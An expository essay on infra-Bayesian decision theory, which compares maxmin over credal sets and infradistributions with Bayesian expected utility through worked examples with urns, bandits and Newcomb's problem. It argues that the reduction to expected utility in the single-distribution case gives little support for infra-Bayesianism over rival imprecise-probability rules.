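# Infra-Bayesianism and Expected Utility: What the One-Distribution Case Shows

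## Expected utility, sets of probabilities and infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should form beliefs, make decisions and learn when it cannot assign a probability to everything that matters. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it in 2020 as part of research on how to prove that advanced AI systems will behave well. It departs from Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent has one probability distribution over the possibilities and should choose the option with the highest expected utility. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of distributions and ranks each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. If the set contains only one distribution, each option has only one expected utility, so the two theories recommend the same choice.

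### Choosing with one distribution

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, since the walker stays dry but has an awkward thing to carry. Leaving it at home has utility 10 under a clear sky and 0 in the rain, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The walker should take the umbrella. In symbols, the expected utility of an act $A$ is

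$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

where $o$ runs over the outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of $o$ if the agent performs $A$, and $U(o)$ is its utility.

Whether to take the umbrella depends on the probability of rain. If that probability is $p$, leaving the umbrella at home is worth $10(1-p)$, which is more than the 5 from taking it when $p$ is below one half. A walker who can say only that the probability is between 0.3 and 0.6 can't use the formula to decide until they choose a single value for $p$.

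Most work on infra-Bayesianism concerns agents that act repeatedly and learn as they go, and it uses "reward" for what philosophers call utility. At each step, such an agent takes an action and receives an observation, and the history is the record of both so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every sequence of past observations. An environment is a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation based on the history and the action taken, regardless of which policy produced the action. A policy and an environment together determine a probability distribution over histories, and so an expected total reward.

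Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons on a machine in each of two rounds, and each payout counts as a reward of 1. The agent knows that the right button pays with probability 0.5. The left button pays with probability 0.8 in a generous environment and 0.2 in a stingy one, and the agent does not know which environment it is in. One policy is to press the right button twice, for an expected total of 1. A second policy is to press the left button first, then press it again if it paid and switch to the right button if it didn't. Its expected total is 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.54 in the generous environment and 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64 in the stingy one.

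A Bayesian agent represents its ignorance with a prior, which gives each environment a probability before any observation. With even odds, trying the left button is worth (1.54 + 0.64)/2 = 1.09, compared with 1 for always pressing the right button. No other policy has a higher expected reward under this prior, so trying the left button is Bayes-optimal. The first press earns no more on average than the right button would, but it is useful because a payout raises the probability of the generous environment from 0.5 to 0.8. The prior also combines the two environments into one. For any policy, the weighted average of the two distributions over histories is itself a single distribution, so the calculation is again plain expected utility.

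### Choosing with a set of distributions

Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and at most 25 are red. The agent knows nothing else about the mixture. A Bayesian could treat the 26 possible compositions as equally likely, which makes the probability of drawing red 0.125. A bet that pays 100 on red is then worth 12.5, and the same bet on black is worth 87.5. But nothing known about the urn favors equal weights over any others. Uncertainty that the agent does not express as a single probability is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote of "unmeasurable uncertainty" in 1921.

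The alternative is to keep every distribution that fits the evidence. A credal set is a closed, convex, non-empty set of probability distributions that represents one state of belief. For the urn, it contains every distribution that gives red a probability between 0 and 0.25. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary, so each decision has a lowest expected reward over the set. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, so it includes a probability of 0.125 for red even though no whole number of balls out of 100 produces it. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) points out that adding the mixtures and the boundary never changes the worst expected reward of any decision, since an average cannot be lower than the lowest value averaged.

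The lower expectation of a quantity is the smallest expected value it takes over the members of the credal set. For a credal set $K$ and a reward $f$,

$$\underline{E}_K[f] = \min_{\mu \in K} E_\mu[f].$$

Maxmin expected utility is the rule that picks the option with the highest lower expectation. Some sources use losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and call the same rule minimax.

Kosoy gives the general case, in which the probability of red runs from $q_{\min}$ to $q_{\max}$, a bet of 100 on red is worth $100\,q_{\min}$, and a bet of 100 on black is worth $100(1-q_{\max})$. Here the red bet is worth 0 and the black bet 75, so the agent prefers the black bet to a certain 50, and a certain 50 to the red bet. The agent does not believe a single pessimistic distribution and apply it to every bet, because the two values come from different members of the set. The worst case for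 the red bet is an urn with no red balls, while the worst case for the black bet is an urn with 25 red balls.

As a result, the values of separate bets no longer add up. Someone who holds both bets receives 100 whichever ball is drawn, yet the separate values sum to 75. With a single distribution they would have to sum to 100. If the agent knew that exactly 20 balls were red, for example, the bets would be worth 20 and 80. The credal set would then be a singleton, meaning it has exactly one member, and the minimum would be the expectation under that member. In the umbrella example, the chance of rain is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. Leaving the umbrella at home has a lower expectation of 4 and taking it has a lower expectation of 5, so the walker takes it.

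Under maxmin, as Kosoy notes, tossing a coin to choose between two options can also be better than either option alone, which is never the case under expected utility. If the agent knows nothing about the colours in the urn, each bet has a lower expectation of 0, but a fair coin toss between red and black wins with probability one half for every possible mixture of balls, so it guarantees an expectation of 50. This assumes that the contents of the urn do not depend on how the coin lands.

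### Where the ideas came from

None of the machinery so far is unique to infra-Bayesianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) credits the term "credal set" to the philosopher Isaac Levi, whose book on the subject appeared in 1980. The article compares a credal set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion and who together make up one person's belief. The statistician Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* followed in 1991 and became a standard foundation for reasoning with lower expectations. A set of probabilities does not by itself determine which action to choose. That also requires a decision rule, and Levi favoured one other than maxmin.

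The classic justification for the maxmin rule comes from economics. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences between uncertain options satisfy a certain list of conditions exactly when the person chooses as if by maxmin, for some utility function and some non-empty, closed and convex set of probabilities. The conditions are weaker than those behind expected utility, and they allow a dislike of unknown odds.

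Kosoy and Appel came to these objects from the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from reward. Their founding text, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), which credits Appel under the pen name Diffractor, presents the theory as building on imprecise probability. According to the text, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel wrote the posts and filled out the proof sketches. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said she had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she began. She said the main novelty was the link to reinforcement learning, together with some generalisation of imprecise probability.

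Infra-Bayesianism generalises credal sets to address a problem with updating. The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each of its members, but an agent that does so can abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. To avoid this, Kosoy and Appel gave each member a scale factor and an added constant, which preserves the expected reward from courses of events that the observation has ruled out. A set of these scaled measures with added constants is an infradistribution, the general infra-Bayesian belief state. Credal sets are the special case with no rescaling and no constants. An agent that fixes its whole policy at the start and follows it doesn't need to update, so it can use credal sets alone.

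A note at the head of the 2020 sequence now recommends that newcomers read Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) instead, because the sequence uses obsolete notation and was not written to teach. Gelb's five-part exposition uses only credal sets until its last part. She began it on commission from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had long worked on such problems, and continued it at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), where Appel also works. The research has meanwhile moved towards bandits, the simplest models of learning by trial and error, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) treats a broad class of these problems, and *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines which of them a computer can solve in reasonable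 time. Both papers use the definition of a credal set given above.

### Laws and a prior over laws

A learning agent needs several hypotheses to choose among. Each hypothesis is an environment in the Bayesian theory, but in infra-Bayesianism it is a law, which assigns to each policy a set of distributions over histories. The simplest way to build a law is to collect some environments, let a policy interact with each, and gather the resulting distributions into a credal set.

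Diffractor and Vanessa object to using the collection of environments itself as the hypothesis because it contains redundant detail. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons and then sees a red or a green light. In one environment the light is always red, and in another it is always green. Adding a third environment, in which the left button gives red and the right button gives green, creates no new possible result for either button, because the first environment already allowed red after left and the second already allowed green after right. The third environment therefore enlarges the collection without changing the law, and only the law matters to an agent that ranks policies by their worst case.

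A law can describe one feature of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example on AXRP is an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero. The matching hypothesis is the set of all distributions that make those bits zero with certainty, and it places no restriction on the other bits. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why a Bayesian could not spread a prior over the same set. Kosoy replied that any such prior averages out to one distribution, which assigns definite probabilities to the other bits, even though those bits may be far too complex for the agent to predict. The underlying worry is that the true environment may be missing from any list of hypotheses an agent can handle.

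The agent does not know which law holds, and here it reasons much as a Bayesian would. It has a prior over laws, which gives each law a probability. If $\zeta(\Lambda)$ is the prior probability of the law $\Lambda$, and $\Lambda(\pi)$ is the set of distributions that this law assigns to the policy $\pi$, the value of the policy is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{\Lambda} \zeta(\Lambda) \min_{\mu \in \Lambda(\pi)} E_\mu[\text{total reward}].$$

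There are thus two levels of uncertainty: ordinary probabilities across the hypotheses, and a worst case within each one.

The machine with two buttons shows how much depends on whether the agent places its uncertainty within a law or between laws. If it places the generous and the stingy environment inside a single law, it values trying the left button at its worst result, 0.64, and prefers to press right twice. Suppose instead that it assigns even odds to two laws. The left button pays with a probability near 0.8 under the first law and near 0.2 under the second, and under both the exact probability may vary from round to round within a margin.

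| What the agent believes about the left button | Right twice | Try left first |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds on 0.8 and 0.2 exactly | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| One law containing both 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Even odds on two laws, 0.75 to 0.85 and 0.15 to 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Even odds on two laws, 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The experiment is still worthwhile with a margin of 0.05 but not with a margin of 0.1, although the middle of each range is the same. Infra-Bayesian agents weigh their hypotheses against one another, learn which ones the evidence supports, and assume the worst only about what each hypothesis leaves unsettled. The common description of them as preparing for the worst is therefore only partly right. How cautious they are in practice depends on how much their hypotheses leave unsettled, which the theory does not fix.

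### The question

The first row of the table is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. The formula for $V$ gives the same result when every set $\Lambda(\pi)$ has one member and the laws are the two environments. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent and calls this recovery of Bayes' rule "an important sanity check" for both the mathematics and the program.

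But the cases where infra-Bayesianism agrees with expected utility give no reason to switch to it, and the claims made for it concern sets with many members. Kosoy made two such claims on AXRP. The first is that the theory gives a fully formal solution to a very large class of Newcomb-like problems, in which the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent's policy. The second is that it can give an agent guarantees in a world that none of its hypotheses describes exactly. She regards the first as a special case of the second, since an agent cannot fully model something that is predicting it. Expected utility has its own defenders on both points, and work on sets of probabilities, games and bandits had addressed some of the same problems before 2020. The remaining questions are what agreement with expected utility on singleton sets shows about the theory, and how much support the other two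 claims add once that earlier work is taken into account.

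## The reduction to expected utility, step by step

An infra-Bayesian belief can be a credal set, an infradistribution or a prior over laws. In each case, a short proof shows that a belief with "one member" reduces to expected utility. But "one member" means something slightly different each time, and for laws it covers more than ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

### Credal sets and infradistributions

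For a credal set the proof takes one line. If $K$ contains only the distribution $\mu$, then

$$\underline{E}_K[f] = \min_{\nu \in \{\mu\}} E_\nu[f] = E_\mu[f]$$

for every reward $f$. Maxmin ranks options by the left-hand side and expected utility ranks them by the right-hand side, so the two rules agree on every list of options, ties included. The possible advantage of tossing a coin between two options disappears too, because the toss is worth the average of the two and an average can't exceed the larger.

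The members of an infradistribution are scaled measures with added constants. Write such a member as $a = (\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution and neither the scale $\lambda$ nor the constant $b$ is negative, and suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. As Aryal and colleagues put it in reward terms, the member gives $f$ the value

$$a(f) = \lambda E_\mu[f] + b,$$

and the infradistribution gives $f$ the smallest value that any member gives it. With a single member and a positive $\lambda$, this already ranks options exactly as $\mu$ does, since multiplying every value by the same positive number and adding the same constant changes no comparison.

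Normalization removes even the change of scale. By definition, an infradistribution must assign the value 0 to a reward that is always 0 and 1 to a reward that is always 1. For a single member, these conditions become $b = 0$ and $\lambda + b = 1$, so $\lambda = 1$, leaving only the probability distribution $\mu$.

The conditions apply to the infradistribution as a whole, so they determine much less when it has more than one member. Consider the pair $(1.5\mu, 0)$ and $(0.4\mu, 0.6)$. The two members give a constant reward of 0 the values 0 and 0.6, so the minimum is 0. They give a constant reward of 1 the values 1.5 and 1, so the minimum is 1. The pair therefore satisfies both conditions, although neither member is a probability distribution. It also gives a guaranteed reward of 0.5 the value 0.75, which no probability distribution would give it.

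Aryal and colleagues state the condition for the reduction as having "exactly one minimal point" rather than one member, because the standard form of an infradistribution always has infinitely many members. Many different sets match in the value they give each reward, and the theory represents them all by the largest, which includes every member that never lowers the minimum.

A fair coin is represented by $(\mu, 0)$. The member $(\mu, 0.3)$ is worth 0.3 more for every reward, so adding it doesn't change any reward's value. A less obvious addition puts weight 0.3 on heads and 0.5 on tails, with a constant of 0.2. Its value is $0.3f(H) + 0.5f(T) + 0.2$, which exceeds the fair coin's value by $0.2(1 - f(H))$. That difference is never negative, because no reward is above 1. The completed set contains both additions and infinitely many others, but the fair coin alone determines the value of every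 reward.

A minimal point is a member that does not arise from another member by this kind of addition. The minimum over the whole set equals the minimum over its minimal points, and two infradistributions with the same minimal points are identical. An infradistribution with one minimal point is therefore equivalent to an ordinary probability distribution, however many members the standard form adds.

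### A prior over one-member laws

Suppose each law $\Lambda$ in the agent's prior assigns just one distribution over histories, $\mu_\Lambda^\pi$, to each policy $\pi$. The minimum in the formula for the value of a policy then has no effect, and

$$V(\pi) = \sum_\Lambda \zeta(\Lambda)\, E_{\mu_\Lambda^\pi}[R] = E_{\bar\mu^\pi}[R], \qquad \bar\mu^\pi = \sum_\Lambda \zeta(\Lambda)\,\mu_\Lambda^\pi,$$

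where $R$ is the total reward. The second equality holds because an average of expectations is the expectation under the averaged distribution. The agent ranks policies by expected reward under a Bayesian mixture.

The reduction to expected utility depends on the prior as well as on each hypothesis having a single member. Aryal and colleagues distinguish two ways of combining hypotheses. A classical mixture picks one member from each hypothesis and averages them using the prior weights, so hypotheses with one member each have only one possible average. A Knightian mixture puts the members of all the hypotheses into one set without weights, so two different one-member hypotheses become a set of two. The agent that faced the machine with two buttons and put both environments in a single law was using a Knightian mixture. An agent with no prior over its hypotheses can therefore depart from expected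 utility even if each hypothesis is a single distribution.

When the laws come from environments, the mixture is itself an environment. Under an environment $e$ and a policy $\pi$, a history of actions $a_t$ and observations $o_t$ has the probability

$$\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1}) \;\prod_t e(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t),$$

where $h_{t-1}$ is the history before step $t$. The first product is the same for every environment, so it factors out of the average. The average of the remaining products does not involve the policy, and dividing its value for a history by its value one step earlier gives the mixture's probability for the latest observation.

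For the machine, the mixture replaces the two environments and the prior with a single environment whose payout probabilities depend on earlier results. It pays on a first left press with probability 0.5. After a payout, it pays on a second left press with probability $(0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2)/0.5 = 0.68$. Trying the left button, and switching to the right if it fails, is then worth $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.68 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.09$, as before.

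### Updating on an observation

The infra-Bayesian update keeps track of the reward the agent would have received had it observed something else. Let $L$ equal 1 on the histories that fit the observation and 0 on the rest, and let $g$ be the reward on the excluded histories. The update restricts $\mu$ to the histories that fit and stores the excluded part, $c = E_\mu[(1-L)g]$, as a constant, so a reward $f$ now has the value $E_\mu[Lf] + c$. Normalization subtracts the value of a zero reward, which is $c$, and divides by the difference between the values of 1 and 0:

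$$\frac{(E_\mu[Lf] + c) - c}{(\mu(L) + c) - c} = \frac{E_\mu[Lf]}{\mu(L)} = E_\mu[f \mid L].$$

Normalization cancels the constant for any $g$, which leaves Bayes' rule, provided the observation had positive probability. With two members, the constants might be 0.5 and 0.25. Normalization subtracts 0.25 from both, so the first member keeps a constant of 0.25, and what the agent would have earned elsewhere can still affect its choice.

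### One-member laws without an environment

The formula for $V$ needs one distribution for each policy, but those distributions need not come from an environment. Suppose two policies can both lead to the same history and then take the same action. If the distributions come from an environment, the next observation must have the same probabilities under both policies, because an environment responds only to the history and the action. Conversely, if a one-member law always meets this condition, the shared probabilities define an environment that produces the law.

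Some laws fail, as in the case of a machine that shows a green or red light before the agent presses left or right. A green light is worth 10 and a red light 0, and pressing left adds 1 in either case. The machine's operator reads the agent's policy in advance and makes the light green with probability 0.9 if the policy is to press right on green, and with probability 0.1 otherwise.

| Press on green | Press on red | Chance of green | Expected reward |
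|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Left | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Right | Right | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Left | Left | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Left | Right | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The light appears before the agent acts, so in any environment its chance $q$ of being green would be the same for all four policies. Always pressing left would then earn an expected $10q + 1$, more than any other policy unless $q$ is 0 or 1, in which case another policy can tie with it. So no environment or prior over environments can reproduce the ranking in the table. Even so, the law gives each policy exactly one distribution, and the agent chooses by expected reward.

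The one-member case thus covers two theories. If the distributions come from environments, the agent does ordinary Bayesian reinforcement learning. If they don't, it maximizes expected utility over policies using policy-dependent hypotheses, which assign a distribution to each policy and need not come from an environment. A prior over such hypotheses again averages out to one distribution per policy. In the light machine, the whole improvement from 2 to 9.1 comes from letting the distribution depend on the policy, and none of it from taking a minimum.

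The implementation by Aryal and colleagues includes a belief of this kind. They tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills or leaves empty an opaque box, and the agent then takes either that box alone or that box and a transparent one. In their version the transparent box holds 1, and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects the agent to take it alone. The agent's policy is to take only the opaque box with probability $p$. A predictor of accuracy $\alpha$ reads the policy and fills the box with probability $p(2\alpha - 1) + (1 - \alpha)$. The expected reward is therefore

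$$10\,[\,p(2\alpha-1) + 1 - \alpha\,] + (1 - p) = 11 - 10\alpha + p\,(20\alpha - 11),$$

and taking one box is best when $\alpha$ is above 0.55, which matches the threshold they report.

This law also fails the test. With an accuracy of 0.9, an agent that always takes one box finds it full with probability 0.9. An agent that decides by a fair coin finds it full with probability 0.5 when it takes one box, although the action is the same. However, the failure doesn't change the expected reward. Suppose that in an ordinary environment, taking one box causes it to be full with probability 0.9 and taking both causes it to be full with probability 0.1. This environment gives the wrong joint probabilities for actions and contents, but it gives every policy the same expected reward as the true rule, $2 + 7p$. Success in this version of the problem is therefore weak evidence that an agent needs policy-dependent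 hypotheses. The light machine is a more demanding case because no environment recommends the right policy there.

The two theories also differ in what happens after an observation. In an environment, policies that differ only in what they do after a certain observation have the same chance of reaching it, and the same expected reward if it does not occur. Bayes' rule subtracts the same constant from each policy's value and divides by the same probability, so their order stays the same. The order can change with the light machine. Two policies might both press left on red, but on green one presses right and the other left. At the start they are worth 9.1 and 2. Conditioning each policy's distribution on green gives 10 for pressing right and 11 for pressing left. The constant was 0.1 and the probability of green 0.9 for the first policy, but 0.9 and 0.1 for the second. Removing these numbers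 is valid for each policy separately, but the agent needs them to compare the policies. An agent with policy-dependent hypotheses has to choose its policy before conditioning, or keep the constants and probabilities for later comparisons.

### Larger sets that act like one distribution

The converse of the reduction does not hold for a fixed list of options, because an agent may choose exactly as an expected utility maximizer would and still have a credal set with many members.

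This happens, for example, when all the members agree on the expected reward of every option. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which exactly 20 are red and the rest are black or green in unknown proportions. Under every member of the credal set, a bet that pays 100 if the ball is red is worth 20, and a bet that pays 100 if it is not red is worth 80. The minimum therefore equals the expectation under any member. Linear bandits, in which an option's average reward is a linear function of its known features, can also fit this pattern when each hypothesis fixes the average reward and leaves the rest of the reward distribution open. The agreement depends on which options are available. If someone adds a bet that pays 100 on green, its expected value ranges from 0 to 80 across the members, and the maxmin agent values it at 0.

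The reduction also holds when the members disagree, provided that one of them is worst for every option. This was true for the walker who put the chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.6. A chance of 0.6 is worst for leaving the umbrella at home, and taking the umbrella is worth the same in any weather, so the walker chose like someone who believed the chance was 0.6. The urn with at most 25 red balls does not meet this condition, because its two bets have different worst cases.

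One experiment by Aryal and colleagues has the same structure as the umbrella example. An agent chooses between two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The first gives 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The true probabilities may change from round to round in ways the agent cannot learn. For a single pull, the pair (0.3, 0.4) is worst for both arms, so the infra-Bayesian agent pulls the second arm, as would a Bayesian certain of (0.3, 0.4). Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed pairs would also pull the second arm.

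With an extra option, the infra-Bayesian agent can choose differently from a Bayesian who is certain of the set's worst member, (0.3, 0.4). Suppose each agent may instead take a side bet that pays 1 if the first arm would have failed. The Bayesian values this bet at 0.7 and switches to it. The infra-Bayesian agent values it at only 0.3, because in the bet's worst case the first arm pays with probability 0.7, so this agent stays with the second arm.

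With repeated pulls, a pair that is worst for each arm need not be worst for each policy. Consider an agent that pulls the second arm once, then uses the first arm for 20 more rounds if it was paid and the second arm for 20 more rounds if it wasn't. If the probabilities stay at (0.3, 0.4), the expected total is 0.4 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.6. If the second arm's probability is 0.8 in the first round and the pair is (0.3, 0.4) afterwards, the total falls to 0.8 + 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 7.2, because the agent is more likely to switch to the worse arm. The best choice is still the same as before. Always pulling the second arm guarantees an expected total of at least 8.4, and no policy does better if the probabilities stay at (0.3, 0.4). That constant pair is a least favourable distribution, meaning one against which the maxmin choice is also the best reply. Such distributions exist in many problems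 where no member is worst for every policy.

For the same reason, a prior can contain a very uninformative law and still produce Bayesian behaviour. Suppose the agent with the two-button machine gives probability 0.45 each to the generous and the stingy environment and 0.1 to a law that places no restriction on the payouts. Under that law, the worst case for every policy is a machine that never pays. Trying the left button is then worth 0.45 × 1.54 + 0.45 × 0.64 = 0.981, and pressing right twice is worth 0.9. A Bayesian who gives probability 0.1 to a machine that never pays would get the same values. The ranking is the same as without the third law because every policy has the same worst case under it.

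All these cases depend on which rewards are available. If the agent has to act like an expected utility maximizer for every possible reward, only singleton credal sets qualify. For any event $A$, the lower expectations of a bet of 1 on $A$ and a bet of 1 against it add up to

$$\min_{\mu \in K} \mu(A) + \min_{\mu \in K}\,(1 - \mu(A)) = 1 - \left(\max_{\mu \in K} \mu(A) - \min_{\mu \in K} \mu(A)\right).$$

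For the urn with at most 25 red balls, this sum is 0.75, which is why the two bets of 100 were together worth 75. The sum equals 1 only if all the members agree on the probability of $A$, and if they agree on every event, they are the same distribution. An observer can tell how far the sum falls below 1 from the agent's choices alone. A maxmin agent values a guaranteed amount at exactly that amount, so offering it a range of guaranteed amounts in place of each bet shows the bet's lower expectation.

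## What agreement on a special case can show

The agreement between infra-Bayesianism and expected utility can look like evidence for the newer theory. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. A good new theory agrees with the old one wherever the old one is right.
2. Infra-Bayesianism agrees with expected utility where expected utility is right, which is when the evidence settles the probabilities.
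3. Doing what every good theory must do counts in a theory's favour.

If all three hold, the agreement supports infra-Bayesianism. There is little reason to dispute the first two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes precise belief as an ideal that both sides of the debate over imprecise probability accept. Its example of a case close to that ideal is a coin of known bias. Kosoy likewise uses a single probability for an urn with exactly 50 red and 50 black balls.

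The trouble lies in the idea that meeting a requirement earns a theory support. Any theory of gravity must imply that a dropped stone falls, but a falling stone gives no reason to prefer one serious theory of gravity to another, because they all imply it. After some evidence $E$, the odds between a theory $T$ and a rival $R$ are

$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid R)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(R)},$$

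so $E$ shifts the odds towards $T$ only if it was less likely under $R$. Expected utility is certain to agree with itself, which means the one-member case can't favour infra-Bayesianism over expected utility. The only rivals it could count against are other theories that replace one distribution with a set.

### Rival rules on one menu

Many such rivals exist because a set of probabilities does not determine which option to choose. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) lists five ways to extend expected utility to credal sets, including maxmin, and Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the same five on a small example. Three options are enough to show the main differences. Let $p$ be the probability of state 1.

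| Option | Pays in state 1 | Pays in state 2 | Worth at $p = 0.3$ | Worth at $p = 0.5$ | Worth at $p = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

An agent that knows $p$ is 0.5 should choose A. Now suppose the agent can't randomize and knows only that $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7. The lowest expected rewards are 3 for A, 3.5 for B and 2.7 for C, so the maxmin choice is B.

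Minimax expected regret compares each option with what the agent could have had. For each distribution in the set, it takes the gap between the best available expected reward and the option's own, and it picks the option whose largest gap is smallest:

$$\min_{a}\; \max_{\mu \in K} \left( \max_{b} E_\mu[b] - E_\mu[a] \right).$$

At $p = 0.3$ the best option is C, and A falls short of it by 3.3 and B by 2.8. At $p = 0.7$ the best option is A, and B falls short of it by 3.5 and C by 4.3. Each option's largest gap is at one end of the range, so the largest gaps are 3.3 for A, 3.5 for B and 4.3 for C. This rule picks A because its largest gap is the smallest.

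The answer depends on the benchmark. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) calls the rule above ex-ante regret and distinguishes it from ex-post regret, which compares each option with the best one in each state. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) uses ex-post regret. With the ex-post benchmark, A loses 0 in state 1 and 9 in state 2, B loses 6.5 and 5.5, and C loses 10 and 0. The worst expected losses over the range are 6.3 for A, 6.2 for B and 7 for C, so the choice switches to B.

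E-admissibility, the rule Levi favoured, allows any option that has the highest expected reward under at least one member of the set. C is best when $p$ is below 9/19 (about 0.474), and A is best above that. The better of the two always has an expected reward of at least 4.74, so B is never best and the rule allows only A and C.

Maximality rejects an option only if a single other option has a higher expected reward under every member. B has a higher expected reward than A when $p$ is below 0.35 and than C when $p$ is above 0.611, so neither A nor C beats B under every member. A and C each beat the other under some members. Maximality therefore allows all three.

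| Rule | When $p$ is 0.5 | When $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | A | B |
| Minimax expected regret, ex-ante | A | A |
| Minimax expected regret, ex-post | A | B |
| E-admissibility | A | A or C |
| Maximality | A | A, B or C |

Troffaes finds a similar spread of answers with a coin whose chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. Of his six options, maxmin picks one that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. E-admissibility allows three options, but not that one, and maximality allows four.

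Allowing the agent to randomize reduces the disagreement on the menu of A, B and C but doesn't end it. Choosing A with probability 9/19 and C otherwise guarantees an expected value of 4.74, so maxmin no longer selects B. Maximality no longer permits B either, because it coincides with E-admissibility once randomized choices are available, as Troffaes notes. But maxmin now selects A with probability of about 0.47, while ex-ante regret selects it with probability of about 0.57.

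### Why the rivals all pass

With one distribution, each of these rules picks the option with the highest expected reward. For regret, the benchmark is then the same number for every option, so the option with the highest expected reward has the smallest gap. Fiechtner and Blanchet point out that this holds for both ex-ante and ex-post regret, although ex-post regret need not be zero. At $p = 0.5$, A has an ex-ante regret of 0 and an ex-post regret of 4.5, and both rules pick it. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) states the same reduction for maximality.

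Interval dominance rejects an option only when its highest expected reward is below the lowest expected reward of some other option. Troffaes proves that it allows every option that maxmin, E-admissibility or maximality allows. If the set contains only one distribution, each option's highest and lowest expected rewards are equal, so interval dominance allows only the options that maximize expected utility. These three rules, and any other rule that avoids interval-dominated options, therefore agree with expected utility in that case.

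There are infinitely many such rules. For example, an agent could score each option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected reward, and each choice of weight gives a different rule. On the menu above, the agent picks A if the weight on the lowest value is below 0.875 and B if it is above. All of these rules pass the one-member test, so the test doesn't help in choosing among them.

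Small sets of distributions don't separate the rules either. Suppose the agent knows only that $p$ is within some margin of 0.5. Up to a margin of 0.026, all the rules in the table pick only A. Maxmin switches from A to B at a margin of 0.15 and ex-ante regret at about 0.22, so these two rules disagree on this menu only between those margins.

When decisions vary continuously, such as how many newspapers to order, we can also compare rules by how quickly their decisions move away from the expected-utility decision as the set grows. Fiechtner and Blanchet study sets that contain every distribution within a given radius of a reference distribution. The maxmin decision typically shifts in proportion to the radius. If rewards vary smoothly and the ordinary optimum is unique, the decision that minimizes ex-ante regret shifts by less than any fixed proportion of the radius, once the radius is small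 enough. With strictly convex quadratic losses, a common class of problems, it doesn't shift at all. Minimax regret therefore typically stays closer to expected utility under these conditions than maxmin, the rule that infra-Bayesianism uses. That is a poor reason to prefer it, since the agent used a set because it doubted the single distribution.

The infra-Bayesian update rule reduces to Bayes' rule when the set has only one member, but so do rival update rules, so this agreement doesn't distinguish infra-Bayesianism from its rivals either. The simplest rival method applies Bayes' rule to each member of the set. Halpern and Leung add a weight to each member, which falls if that member made the observation unlikely compared with the others. They also describe Epstein and Schneider's method, which drops members whose relative likelihood is below a threshold. When the set has only one member,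 there are no others to compare it with, so it keeps its full weight and is never dropped. All three methods then give the same result as Bayes' rule.

Even if the test favoured maxmin over some rival, infra-Bayesianism would deserve little of the credit, because maxmin over credal sets dates back at least to Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 work.

### What the test does exclude

Some rules disagree with expected utility even when the agent knows the exact distribution. The statistician Abraham Wald studied a maximin rule that ranks options only by their reward in their worst state. On the menu those rewards are 0 for A, 3.5 for B and 0 for C, so the rule picks B even if the agent knows that $p$ is exactly 0.5, when B's expected reward is 1.5 below the best option's. It would still pick B if state 1 were almost certain. The older minimax regret rule, which Halpern and Leung trace to Niehans and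 Savage, also ignores probabilities. The largest regrets over the two states are 9 for A, 6.5 for B and 10 for C, so this rule picks B at every value of $p$.

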